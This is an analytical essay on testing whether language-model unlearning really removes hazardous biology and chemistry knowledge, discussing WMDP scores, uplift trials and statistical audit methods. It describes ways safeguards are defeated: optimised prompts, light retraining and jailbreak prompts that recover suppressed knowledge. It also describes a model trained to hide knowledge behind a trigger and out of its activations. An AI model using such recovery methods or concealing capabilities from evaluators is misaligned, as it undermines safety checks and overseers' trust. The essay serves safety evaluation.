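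Dingeto classifies a method as concealing knowledge if a prompt, a password or some other trigger can recover the ability without changing the weights, and as erasing it otherwise. Dingeto classifies RMU as erasure. But the optimised string that raised the RMU model's score to 53.9% was a prompt and didn't change the weights. By Dingeto's criterion, RMU on Zephyr-7B therefore conceals knowledge, unless nearly all of that gain came from the kind of trick that Feng and colleagues demonstrated.

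The readout can also fail to detect knowledge that is certainly present. Dingeto trained a model to answer well when the prompt contained a trigger, to answer badly without it, and to keep the right answer from showing in its activations. With the trigger, the model still got 71% of the questions right. Without it, recognition fell to 0.34, compared with 0.31 for questions whose answers the model had never known.

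## Would a model without the tested facts be unable to help with a weapon?

Even if an unlearning method permanently removed the answers to all WMDP questions from a model, the model could still read, reason and write, and it would retain the general biology and chemistry that its developer wanted to keep. Whether it could help someone build a weapon would depend on how much of that help consists of recalling the lost facts, and on whether the person can find them elsewhere.

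### Help that isn't recall

Someone baking bread for the first time could use several kinds of help.

| Kind of help | Example |
|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | Naming the gas that makes dough rise |
| Planning | Working out what to buy and when to start, to have bread by noon |
| Adapting a procedure | Changing the recipe for a cold kitchen |
| Finding a fault | Explaining why the last loaf stayed flat |
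| Judging a draft | Reading the baker's own recipe and pointing out what is missing |

WMDP's biology questions mostly test recall. Multiple-choice questions can also test troubleshooting, for example by describing a flat loaf of bread and listing four possible causes, and some of WMDP's cybersecurity questions already ask the model to interpret code. Planning and judging a draft are harder to test this way, because there are many good plans and a plan can go wrong at any step. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that WMDP evaluates factual knowledge, and that real biological risk may depend on other abilities, such as interpreting images and using software tools.

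Losing facts also makes a model worse at the other kinds of help. A model that doesn't know that heat kills yeast can't explain why dough left in a hot oven failed to rise. But it could still notice that a recipe lists 500 grams of flour and then uses a kilogram. People who already know the facts can get that sort of help from a model that lacks them.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a formula that makes it easier to see when the facts matter. They treat an attack as a chain of stages that must all succeed. If $p_k$ is the chance of getting through stage $k$ after succeeding at all the earlier ones, the chance of completing the chain is

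$$P_{\text{success}}=\prod_k p_k$$

Suppose a project has five stages. The first is finding the facts, and a person with a search engine succeeds at it 80% of the time. Each of the other four stages succeeds half the time, so the overall chance of success is $0.8\times0.5^4$, or 5%. A model that only supplies facts might raise the first stage to 95% and the overall chance to 5.9%. A model that has none of the facts, but helps with planning and fault-finding, might raise each later stage to 60% and the overall chance to 10.4%.

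The order reverses if the facts are hard to find. If the chance of success at the first stage is 10%, the model that supplies facts raises the total chance from 0.6% to 5.9%, while the model without them raises it only to 1.3%. So removing facts from a model protects most when they are hard to find with a search engine. Anterola and colleagues applied their formula to cyberattacks but judged the evidence for biology too thin to support a numerical threshold.

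The facts WMDP tests are probably not the hard-to-find ones. Li and colleagues left out the most sensitive material, and they wrote that some of the included biology topics consist mainly of knowledge a low-skilled person can easily get from routine online sources. The test covers one stage of the chain, the release of a pandemic agent, only through its historical questions. They hoped that a model that lost a neighbouring field would also lose much of the dangerous knowledge. That's plausible for a method as broad as RMU, but less so for one that removes particular facts and leaves the rest of the subject intact.

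### Putting the facts back in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested how models perform when given the facts they lack. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts in WMDP's biology forget set. Each question had to be answerable by an expert without the abstract, and hard for a non-expert without it but trivial with it. The models answered the questions both closed-book, from the question alone, and open-book, with the abstract in the prompt.

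Models trained on data with the hazardous documents filtered out still did well when the prompt included an abstract containing the answer. Filtered models that had also undergone circuit breaking failed even with the abstract. All the defences failed when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further and also gave them the abstract.

The circuit-broken models can't have failed for lack of knowledge, because the prompt contained the answer. Their failure resembles one that Thaker and colleagues saw, in which one virus name stopped an RMU model from answering a question about scars. For a company that keeps its model on its own servers, this disruption may be more useful than a lack of knowledge, since it also blocks help with documents that the user supplies.

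The open-book test was also very easy, since the model only had to find a sentence in an abstract and match it to an option. Combining methods from several papers, or noticing that a method won't work with the equipment at hand, is much harder, and models this small would presumably do it poorly. The experiment shows that filtering can't stop a model from using facts it is given, but it doesn't measure how much that would help a person.

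O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the answer is often not much. If a model can find the dangerous information with a search tool, they point out, the person could use the search tool directly. (They also see a use for filtered models here. A company could connect the model to a database of sensitive biology for users it trusts, and withhold the database from everyone else.)

One result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) fits this view. The study compared novices who had access to language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. The novices with models did better on seven of the eight. The exception was a long virology design task for which everyone received the key published paper. Novices without models averaged 0.582 on that task and those with models averaged 0.534, a difference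 that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models had less to add because participants had to read the paper they were given rather than search for literature.

This is only suggestive, because the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions to participants, and the models sometimes refused to help. The search argument also assumes that the model merely relays what it finds. A model that reads twenty papers, discards eighteen and explains the other two in plain language does more than a search engine. The model would still have the general scientific knowledge it needs to do this.

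### The same factual score, twice the procedural score

Amazon's safety report, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), combines WMDP's biology and chemistry questions with three tests of laboratory procedure. ProtocolQA tests whether a model can fix a single error inserted into a procedure. BioLP-bench requires long written answers about 11 real protocols, and a language model grades the answers. The Virology Capabilities Test covers troubleshooting in complex virology work, and expert virologists average only 22.1% on it, even with the internet.

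| Test | Nova 1.0 Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| WMDP chemistry | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-bench | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 30% | 29% |

Nova 1.0 Pro and Nova 2.0 Lite score about the same on WMDP biology, but Nova 2.0 Lite scores roughly twice as high on two of the procedural tests. An evaluator who had only the WMDP biology scores would think the two models were about equally capable in biology. Some of the gap may exist because Amazon reports Nova 2.0 Lite's best result from three reasoning settings. WMDP may also be too easy to separate models at this level.

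Three models from one company can't establish how closely factual and procedural scores are related. A better study would correlate WMDP scores across a wide range of models with how well each model helps people do practical work, but nobody seems to have published one. The Nova figures also come from the top of the scale, so they don't show that a model at 25% on WMDP could do well on the procedural tests, which require a lot of facts themselves.

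Krishna and colleagues also report an uplift study with nearly 800 participants, which the consultancy Nemesys Insights ran with Amazon. Nova 2.0 Lite fell below Amazon's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, despite its scores of 82% and 71% on WMDP. The model provided meaningful uplift only in the radiological domain, where it improved the scientific and technical parts of participants' attack plans. Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring.

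WMDP has no radiological section. If Amazon had relied on WMDP alone, it would have had high scores in two domains where the study found no meaningful uplift, and no score in the domain where the study did find meaningful uplift. Chance-level scores on all three parts of WMDP would also not have shown whether the model could help with a radiological weapon.

### Creating a plan and revising one

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, describe a method for such studies in detail in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Their study may be the one in the Nova report, although they don't name the model and they report 527 participants.

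One framework separates two kinds of uplift. Generative uplift is the improvement when a model helps someone create a plan from scratch, and revisionist uplift is the improvement when it helps someone revise a plan they already have. The framework uses three groups of non-experts to measure both.

| Group | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Plan with internet search only | Revise the same plan with the model |
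| Control only | Plan with internet search only | – |
| Treatment only | Plan with the model | – |

Experts scored each stage for accuracy, completeness, likelihood of success and other qualities, without knowing which plans had involved the model. To measure generative uplift, Gupta and colleagues compare the treatment group's plans with all the plans people made without the model on day 1. To measure revisionist uplift, they compare the crossover group's revised plans with the same people's originals. They count uplift as material only if, on at least one measure, both comparisons are statistically significant and both gains are at least 10% of the scale.

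In the revisionist comparison, the control group didn't come back on day 2, so nobody revised a plan without the model. Part of any improvement could therefore come from the four extra hours of work, which would make the model look more useful for revision than it is. Extra time can't produce a finding of material uplift by itself, because the rule also requires a generative gain.

Only the radiological domain met the rule. In the chemical domain, the model helped people improve the operational, non-scientific parts of an existing plan but gave no technical uplift. Biology showed the least uplift of the four. In at least one domain, the generative and revisionist results were both statistically significant but pointed in opposite directions, so measuring only one would have been misleading. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer crossed their thresholds after further safety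 training and changes to the content filters.

The experts also rated the quality of the model's instruction, but those ratings are a poor guide to uplift, because high-quality answers add little if the person could have found equally good ones without the model. The experts judged the instruction expert-level or better in 69% of chemical cases and 68% of radiological cases, yet only the radiological plans showed material uplift over what people managed with a search engine.

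A model has to supply the content when it creates a plan, but it can work from what the user has already written when it revises one. Losing facts should therefore reduce generative uplift more than revisionist uplift, though this is a guess because Gupta and colleagues didn't test an unlearned model. A WMDP score doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of uplift.

The choice of baseline also affects what an uplift study measures. In a small trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices planned how to recreate a dangerous virus with help from either Beam or another model, Kimi K3. The mean score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. According to the report, the result is not statistically significant. Beam's low score could come from refusals as easily as from missing knowledge, and comparing two models doesn't show whether either one is more useful than a search engine.

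### Novices in a laboratory

These studies all judged written answers or plans. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' safety classifiers. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got objectives but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

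The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

| Outcome | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell culture task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

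Only nine people completed the core sequence, so the first row could reflect anything from a large benefit to a large handicap. The difference in cell culture is close to statistically significant across all participants and is significant among those who attended regularly. People with models also finished that task about six days sooner.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical similar task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Access may therefore have slightly lowered the chance of success or raised it substantially, but it seems unlikely to have multiplied it by much more than 2.6. The group with access was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The language models probably gave a modest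 benefit, mainly by helping people get started and make progress.

The trial was too small to rule out a benefit on the main outcome. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

#### Why high scores didn't translate

Hong and colleagues chose these models because they did well on biology benchmarks, including the same troubleshooting tests that Amazon used. Those tests are closer to laboratory work than WMDP is, yet models that scored well on them still provided only a modest benefit. A high WMDP score is therefore weak evidence that a model would make a novice dangerous, which agrees with what Li and colleagues wrote when they published the test.

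One explanation the researchers offer is that benchmarks leave out much of what makes the work hard. Expert-written questions use the right terms and contain the relevant details, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. Handling cells without contaminating them and noticing when they look unhealthy are also difficult to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

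The other explanation is that the participants didn't use the models well. About 40% of those with access to a model never uploaded a picture to it. If poor use was the main problem, people with more practice would gain more, and the trial understates the risk. However, heavier users did no better on the cell culture task than lighter ones, which is some evidence against this explanation.

The models also often gave wrong sequences and reagents in the DNA assembly task. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without models, but asked for the correct materials about as often. General knowledge of the technique evidently wasn't enough to apply it to a particular case.

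Zhang and colleagues' participants used models of the same generation and gained far more. Their average accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. (The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds, and the ratio of accuracies is about three and a half.) But most of the tasks were exam questions, and 80.5% of the people with models said the models gave them direct answers to key questions. The study therefore largely measured how much of a model's own test score a person using it could reproduce. On a molecular biology test, models working alone scored 0.492 and novices using them scored 0.253, so even there the novices did not get the full benefit of the models' ability.

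The two figures, 1.4 and three and a half, measure different things. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer-based work and laboratories. It recommends measuring the acquisition of information, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure separately. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller pilot at Los Alamos, which was inconclusive. According to Gupta and colleagues, it had ten participants and showed a trend in favour of the group with AI.

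#### What the trial means for a low score

Hong and colleagues tested whether access to models that know a lot of biology is enough to make novices succeed. They didn't test whether a model needs that knowledge to be useful, because every model in the trial had it. A third group using a model with the knowledge removed would have tested that directly. The trial still puts a rough limit on what removing the knowledge could have achieved for these people and models, because removal can't take away more uplift than the models gave. For a typical task, that uplift was probably less than a 2.6-fold increase.

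That limit applies to mid-2025 models. The newest in the trial were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which participants could use only in the last few weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate for the most capable systems, and note that newer tools built for biology make fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing protocols. Their participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project.

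A model without the tested facts could still help well-resourced groups. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* distinguishes lone actors, who mainly gain information and troubleshooting help from AI but still lack practical skill, from organised groups, which can act on information by pooling skills and equipment. Well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms because they start from a higher level, but a small improvement to a capable programme could do more harm than a large improvement in an amateur's abilities. These groups are also the most likely to know the facts in WMDP already, so they would lose little if a model forgot them. They could still use it to check their calculations or find out why an experiment had failed.

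## How should a claim of removal be tested?

Failed attempts to draw out dangerous knowledge by prompting can support a claim that users of a hosted model can't get that knowledge from it. A claim that the knowledge has been removed also requires evidence that further training doesn't bring it back.

Before accepting either claim, a reader would need to see more than a WMDP score near 25%:

- the scoring rule, the treatment of invalid answers, and the letter counts before and after unlearning
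- results for the same facts in several formats, including written answers
- results from a model that shows what ignorance looks like on the same test
- every attempt to recover the knowledge, including the failures
- results on harmless questions close to the topic, some of them with hazardous terms in the wording

### Failing to rule out guessing

A score that isn't significantly above 25% doesn't necessarily mean the model is guessing, though researchers often treat it that way. The test may have too few questions to detect a real difference.

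Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, divided sets of 735 questions into as many as four random groups and unlearned the groups in stages. They needed a rule for when a group counted as forgotten. The smallest groups had about 184 questions, which gives a guessing model a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{4}{735}}\approx 0.032$$

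Three standard errors above 25% is just under 35%, so they set the threshold at 35%. Putting that into the guessing formula gives

$$k=\frac{0.35-0.25}{0.75}\approx 0.13$$

A model could therefore answer about 13% of the questions (24 of the 184) without guessing and still count as having lost the knowledge. The true share could be higher, because a model whose real accuracy was 40% would sometimes score 35% on so few questions.

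Qian and colleagues kept the same threshold for larger groups, although they noted that the calculation would justify a lower one. They found that the choice made little difference to their results. Their main evidence was how much accuracy came back after retraining, so the threshold matters less in their paper than it would to a developer who used it to declare a model safe.

Some scores were also too low to be explained by guessing. After layered unlearning with RMU, accuracy on the first WMDP group fell to 15%, more than three standard errors below the 25% expected from guessing. A model might score that low because it had come to prefer short options, since WMDP's right answers are often the longest, or because it recognised the right answers and avoided them. A test that only requires accuracy to fall below a set limit would count 15% as a success in both cases.

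### Setting the margin first

An equivalence test shifts the burden of proof to the claim of removal. The evaluator decides in advance how much leftover knowledge would be tolerable, then assumes the model has at least that much until the data show otherwise.

Suppose the evaluator will tolerate a model that knows 5% of the answers. Under the guessing formula, this raises expected accuracy by $0.05\times0.75$, or 3.75 points, to 28.75%. On WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, a model with that accuracy has a standard error of

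$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2875\times0.7125}{1273}}\approx 0.0127$$

To reject that much knowledge at the usual 5% level, the observed score must be at least 1.645 standard errors below 28.75%, which means at most 26.6%, or 339 right answers. The same calculation for the lower limit of 21.25% requires at least 295. A model that is only guessing would score between 295 and 339 about 85% of the time.

The table compares this with the three-standard-error rule for tests of different lengths.

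| Questions | Highest score that passes as guessing | Answers known at that score | Scores that pass the equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 184 | 34.6% | 13% | None |
| 735 | 29.8% | 6% | 23.8% to 26.0% |
| 1,273 | 28.6% | 5% | 23.2% to 26.6% |

A shorter test is easier to pass under the three-standard-error rule. Under the equivalence test, no score on 184 questions can pass, which is correct because 184 questions are too few to show that a model knows less than 5% of the answers.

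Choosing the margin requires a judgement about danger rather than statistics. Five per cent of the biology questions is about 64 answers, and a biosecurity expert should decide whether that is acceptable. An equivalence test also does not address letter collapse.

### What to compare the score with

On a four-option test, comparing a score with 25% shows only whether the model does about as well as guessing. Comparing it with the original model's score shows how much the treatment changed performance. For written answers, which have no natural guessing rate, this comparison also shows whether the original model could answer the questions. But a large drop can come from general damage to the model as easily as from forgetting.

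The best comparison is a model trained without the material, like O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, but few developers have one because they would have to train it from scratch.

TOFU, the test about invented authors, is designed to allow this comparison, since researchers can train one model on all the authors and another without the ones to be forgotten. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual measure. For each question, researchers divide the probability a model assigns to wrong answers by the probability it assigns to a right one. They then use a statistical test to compare the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with that in the model that never saw the authors. If the p-value is above 0.05, the two models count as indistinguishable.

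Under that rule, failing to find a difference also counts as proof that there is none. Turani and colleagues' method, GUARD-IT, got a p-value of 0.77 on a small Llama model when it had to forget 1% of the material, but 0.0014 when it had to forget 5%. They note that the larger set gives the test more power, though forgetting more is also harder. Another method passed with a p-value of 0.58 after its model had largely broken down.

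GUARD-IT also shows that a model can pass this comparison without any removal. It leaves the weights unchanged and, when a question resembles the forget set, rotates the model's activations away from the forbidden topic while the model runs. Turani and colleagues say that the content stays in the parameters and that anyone with the weights can recover the original model. Matching the outputs of a model that lacks the knowledge is therefore good evidence about what users will see, but it can't establish what the weights contain.

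### Three recommendations

Feng and colleagues recommend publishing a table of leakage across formats, showing how often each unlearned model still gives the forgotten information when it chooses a letter, writes a letter or writes out the answer. Unlearning is supposed to keep the information from coming out in any form, so the worst result in the table matters more than the average. They accept that dependence on the format isn't always a problem in other settings, since some tasks have a natural format. The table should include the original model for comparison, because a model can score 25% by guessing on four-option questions, while 25% on written answers means it gave a quarter of the facts.

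They also want researchers to state an injection budget, a limit on how much information a recovery test may add to the model. They offer two ways to measure it, both of which they admit are heuristic: counting the bits an attacker can put in, and checking whether training on supposedly unrelated questions improves a model that never had the knowledge.

Ten retraining samples of 1,024 tokens each, from a vocabulary of 32,000, could carry about 153,000 bits, while the answers to all 1,273 biology questions need only about 2,500. A limit based on bits would therefore rule out the retraining by Łucki and colleagues on ten harmless samples, which is some of the best evidence that RMU leaves knowledge in place. A more direct way to check whether the text taught the answers is to train a model that never knew them on the same text.

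A budget also needs to cover the kind of material used. Qian and colleagues retrained their layered RMU model on the last of three groups of WMDP material, then tested it on the first. Accuracy rose from 15% to 26% when they retrained it on exam questions, but to 36% when they used ordinary text. An evaluator who tried only the questions would have reported a score close to guessing. (Some of the extra gain could be new learning, since the text covered related subjects.)

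The remaining recommendation is to use memorisation tests, such as the adversarial compression ratio, as a strict test of whether knowledge remains. If a model still passes one after unlearning, Feng and colleagues would conclude that unlearning failed. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive, because a model can know a fact without memorising any sentence about it.

The difficulty is deciding how short the added string must be, relative to the answer it brings out, to indicate memorisation. In Feng and colleagues' own test, the string was shorter than the answer for more than half of the RMU model's biology results. This may not show memorisation, because the prompt also contained the question, which supplies a lot of information. A fair cut-off would have to come from a model that had never seen the answers.

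### Grading written answers

A written answer has no letter to check, so somebody has to decide whether it is right. Comparing it automatically with a reference answer is quick but can be badly misleading. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from TOFU in which the reference answer is that an invented author "predominantly wrote in the genre of Love Inspired". Only the last two of its twelve words answer the question. A model that copied the sentence but named a different two-word genre would match ten of the twelve words, while a model that gave only the correct genre would match two. The paper separates informative words from structural ones to decide which to unlearn, but a grader could use the same distinction.

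Most recent work uses another language model to judge the answers. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) apply an unusually strict rule, counting a fact as forgotten only if no answer reveals it to the judge. They test 25 facts about each topic, such as the Challenger disaster. They ask about each fact directly, then in reverse (giving the fact and asking for the event), and then indirectly, without naming the event. Each question has 15 rewordings.

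The table gives the percentage of the Challenger facts that versions of Llama 3.2 3B revealed. JensUn++ is the researchers' own method, which trains a model to refuse.

| Model | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Any question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 96 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Judged by direct questions alone, RMU seems to have removed all but one of the 25 facts. But the model revealed 20 of the 25 when the researchers also asked questions that didn't name the disaster, which fits the earlier evidence that RMU's effect depends on particular terms in the prompt. The reverse questions matter less for weapons, because the user has to supply the dangerous detail and gets back only the name of the topic. JensUn++ keeps the facts hidden when the questions are worded in many ways, but a model that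 has learned to refuse may still know them.

A strict rule like this is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. With three kinds of question and 15 rewordings, each fact gets about 45 chances to leak. If the judge wrongly credited 1% of bad answers, independently each time, a model that knew nothing would appear to know

$$1-0.99^{45}\approx 36\%$$

of the facts. The near-zero results for JensUn++ suggest that the judge rarely did this with refusals, which are easy to recognise. Vague or half-right answers are harder.

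Experts can estimate the judge's error rates by grading a sample themselves. If the judge accepts a share $s$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones, and it marks a share $g$ of all answers as right, the true share is

$$p=\frac{g-f}{s-f}$$

If a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and it accepts 8% of a model's answers, only about 3.5% of them are right. Error rates measured on fluent answers may not apply to an unlearned model's broken ones, so experts need to grade a sample of each model's answers.

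Even a perfect judge of correctness wouldn't measure usefulness. An explanation of why bread rises could correctly name carbon dioxide but tell the baker to mix the yeast with boiling water, which would kill it. A grader could mark the essential points of an answer separately and record whether any error would make the procedure fail. A plausible wrong answer gives an attacker no real help and may waste their time, but if it is fluent, it can fool a judge that doesn't know the subject.

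Refusals and gibberish need their own categories, since neither is evidence of ignorance. Peleg and colleagues asked a harmless question about which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger". The original model correctly answered L, while the RMU model mostly repeated the word "Answer". An auditor who asked only about the Challenger disaster might have recorded similar output as successful forgetting.

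Such a test is also harder to publish safely than a multiple-choice test, whose answer key is only a list of letters. A full set of reference answers on pathogens would be useful to an attacker, and the untreated model's responses might be too. A developer could keep the references private, have outside experts check a sample of the grades, and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions beforehand to prove that nobody changed them. It could also apply the same unlearning method to a harmless subject and publish everything from that test. This would show how the method tends to fail, but not whether it worked on the hazardous subject.

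### What recent papers report

Much of the 2026 work on unlearning still relies on accuracy. In their main text, Turani and colleagues report two results for hazardous knowledge in Zephyr-7B: GUARD-IT lowered the model's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, and on MMLU from 58.90% to 58.05%. They count this as an improvement on RMU, after which the model scored 28.20% and 57.50%. But chance could produce the 1.7-point difference in cybersecurity accuracy. And by Easley and Farquhar's estimate of how many of the cybersecurity questions are harmless, a perfectly unlearned Zephyr-7B should score about 28% on them.

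The same paper tests GUARD-IT much more thoroughly on invented authors, and measures how often the software recognises a forbidden question. It recognised 86% of plain questions and 74% of those wrapped in jailbreak prompts. For a safeguard that works only when it recognises the topic, the recognition rate on hazardous questions would be more informative than the accuracy.

*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) includes a table of WMDP "auxiliary" results that covers physics, law and economics questions from MMLU and no weapons questions. The table ranks lower scores as better without any limit, so the paper's method comes first in economics with 14.2%, against 27.3% for RMU. A model that guesses would average 25%, and even on a test of only 200 questions it would almost never score as low as 14.2%. The model may have been avoiding right answers, or the scoring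 may have counted missing answers as wrong, but neither would be a reason to prefer 14.2% to 25%.

Other papers go further. Pan and Wang asked follow-up questions, Ronchetti measured how often models complied with written requests as well as their WMDP accuracy, and Peleg and colleagues varied the form of the question. O'Brien and colleagues' 2025 study comes closest to a full audit. It used questions that can't be answered by shortcuts, a cloze test, attempts to recover the knowledge, and models trained without the documents. None of these papers combines all of these methods with expert-graded written answers on hazardous topics.

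### An invented model at 26%

Suppose a developer reports that its model has lost its hazardous biology knowledge, citing a drop in WMDP accuracy from 64% to 26% while MMLU accuracy fell by one point. An auditor gets access to the model's weights and to a comparison model of the same size, which the developer trained without the hazardous documents. The figures below are made up, and the results for written answers are already corrected for the judge's errors.

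| Check | Original | Unlearned | Never trained on the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter scoring | 64% | 26% | 41% |
| Letter scoring, corrected for letter preference | 65% | 37% | 41% |
| Cloze questions | 45% | 26% | 26% |
| Written answers | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| Written answers to harmless questions with one hazardous term | 78% | 15% | 76% |
| Written answers, best of 1,000 attack prompts | 46% | 3% | 2% |
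| Corrected letter scoring after retraining on ten unrelated samples | 65% | 60% | 41% |
| Written answers after the same retraining | 40% | 32% | 1% |

The model answered 331 of 1,273 questions correctly (26%), which passes the equivalence test with a 5% margin. The auditor can conclude that the model scores about as well as random guessing. But it scores 15 points below a model that lacks the knowledge, so something other than forgetting must be lowering its score.

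Much of this comes from the unlearned model's preference for C, which it answers on 57% of the questions. Correcting for that preference raises its accuracy to 37%. The corrected score is not evidence that hazardous knowledge survived, because the comparison model scores slightly higher without knowing the hazardous facts.

The unlearned model matches the comparison model on the cloze and written tests, as expected if the hazardous facts had been removed. But it answers only 15% of the harmless questions, while the comparison model answers 76%. The gap is mostly because the unlearned model writes gibberish when a question contains a hazardous term. Its failure on the hazardous questions could have the same cause, so the written results can't establish that the facts are gone.

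The auditor's 1,000 attack prompts recover almost none of the answers from the hosted model. This supports a claim only about that model and the number and kinds of prompts tried.

After retraining on ten unrelated samples, the unlearned model's score on written answers rises from 1% to 32%, while the comparison model's stays at 1%, so the samples didn't teach the answers. The knowledge was still in the weights, and anyone who had them could restore most of it with little effort. The developer would have to withdraw the claim of removal, and the 26% score would not justify publishing the weights.

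If retraining had left the unlearned model at 1%, the auditor could have listed the recovery attempts and reported that they had failed. The developer's claim would then have been much more credible, though a better attack might still have disproved it.
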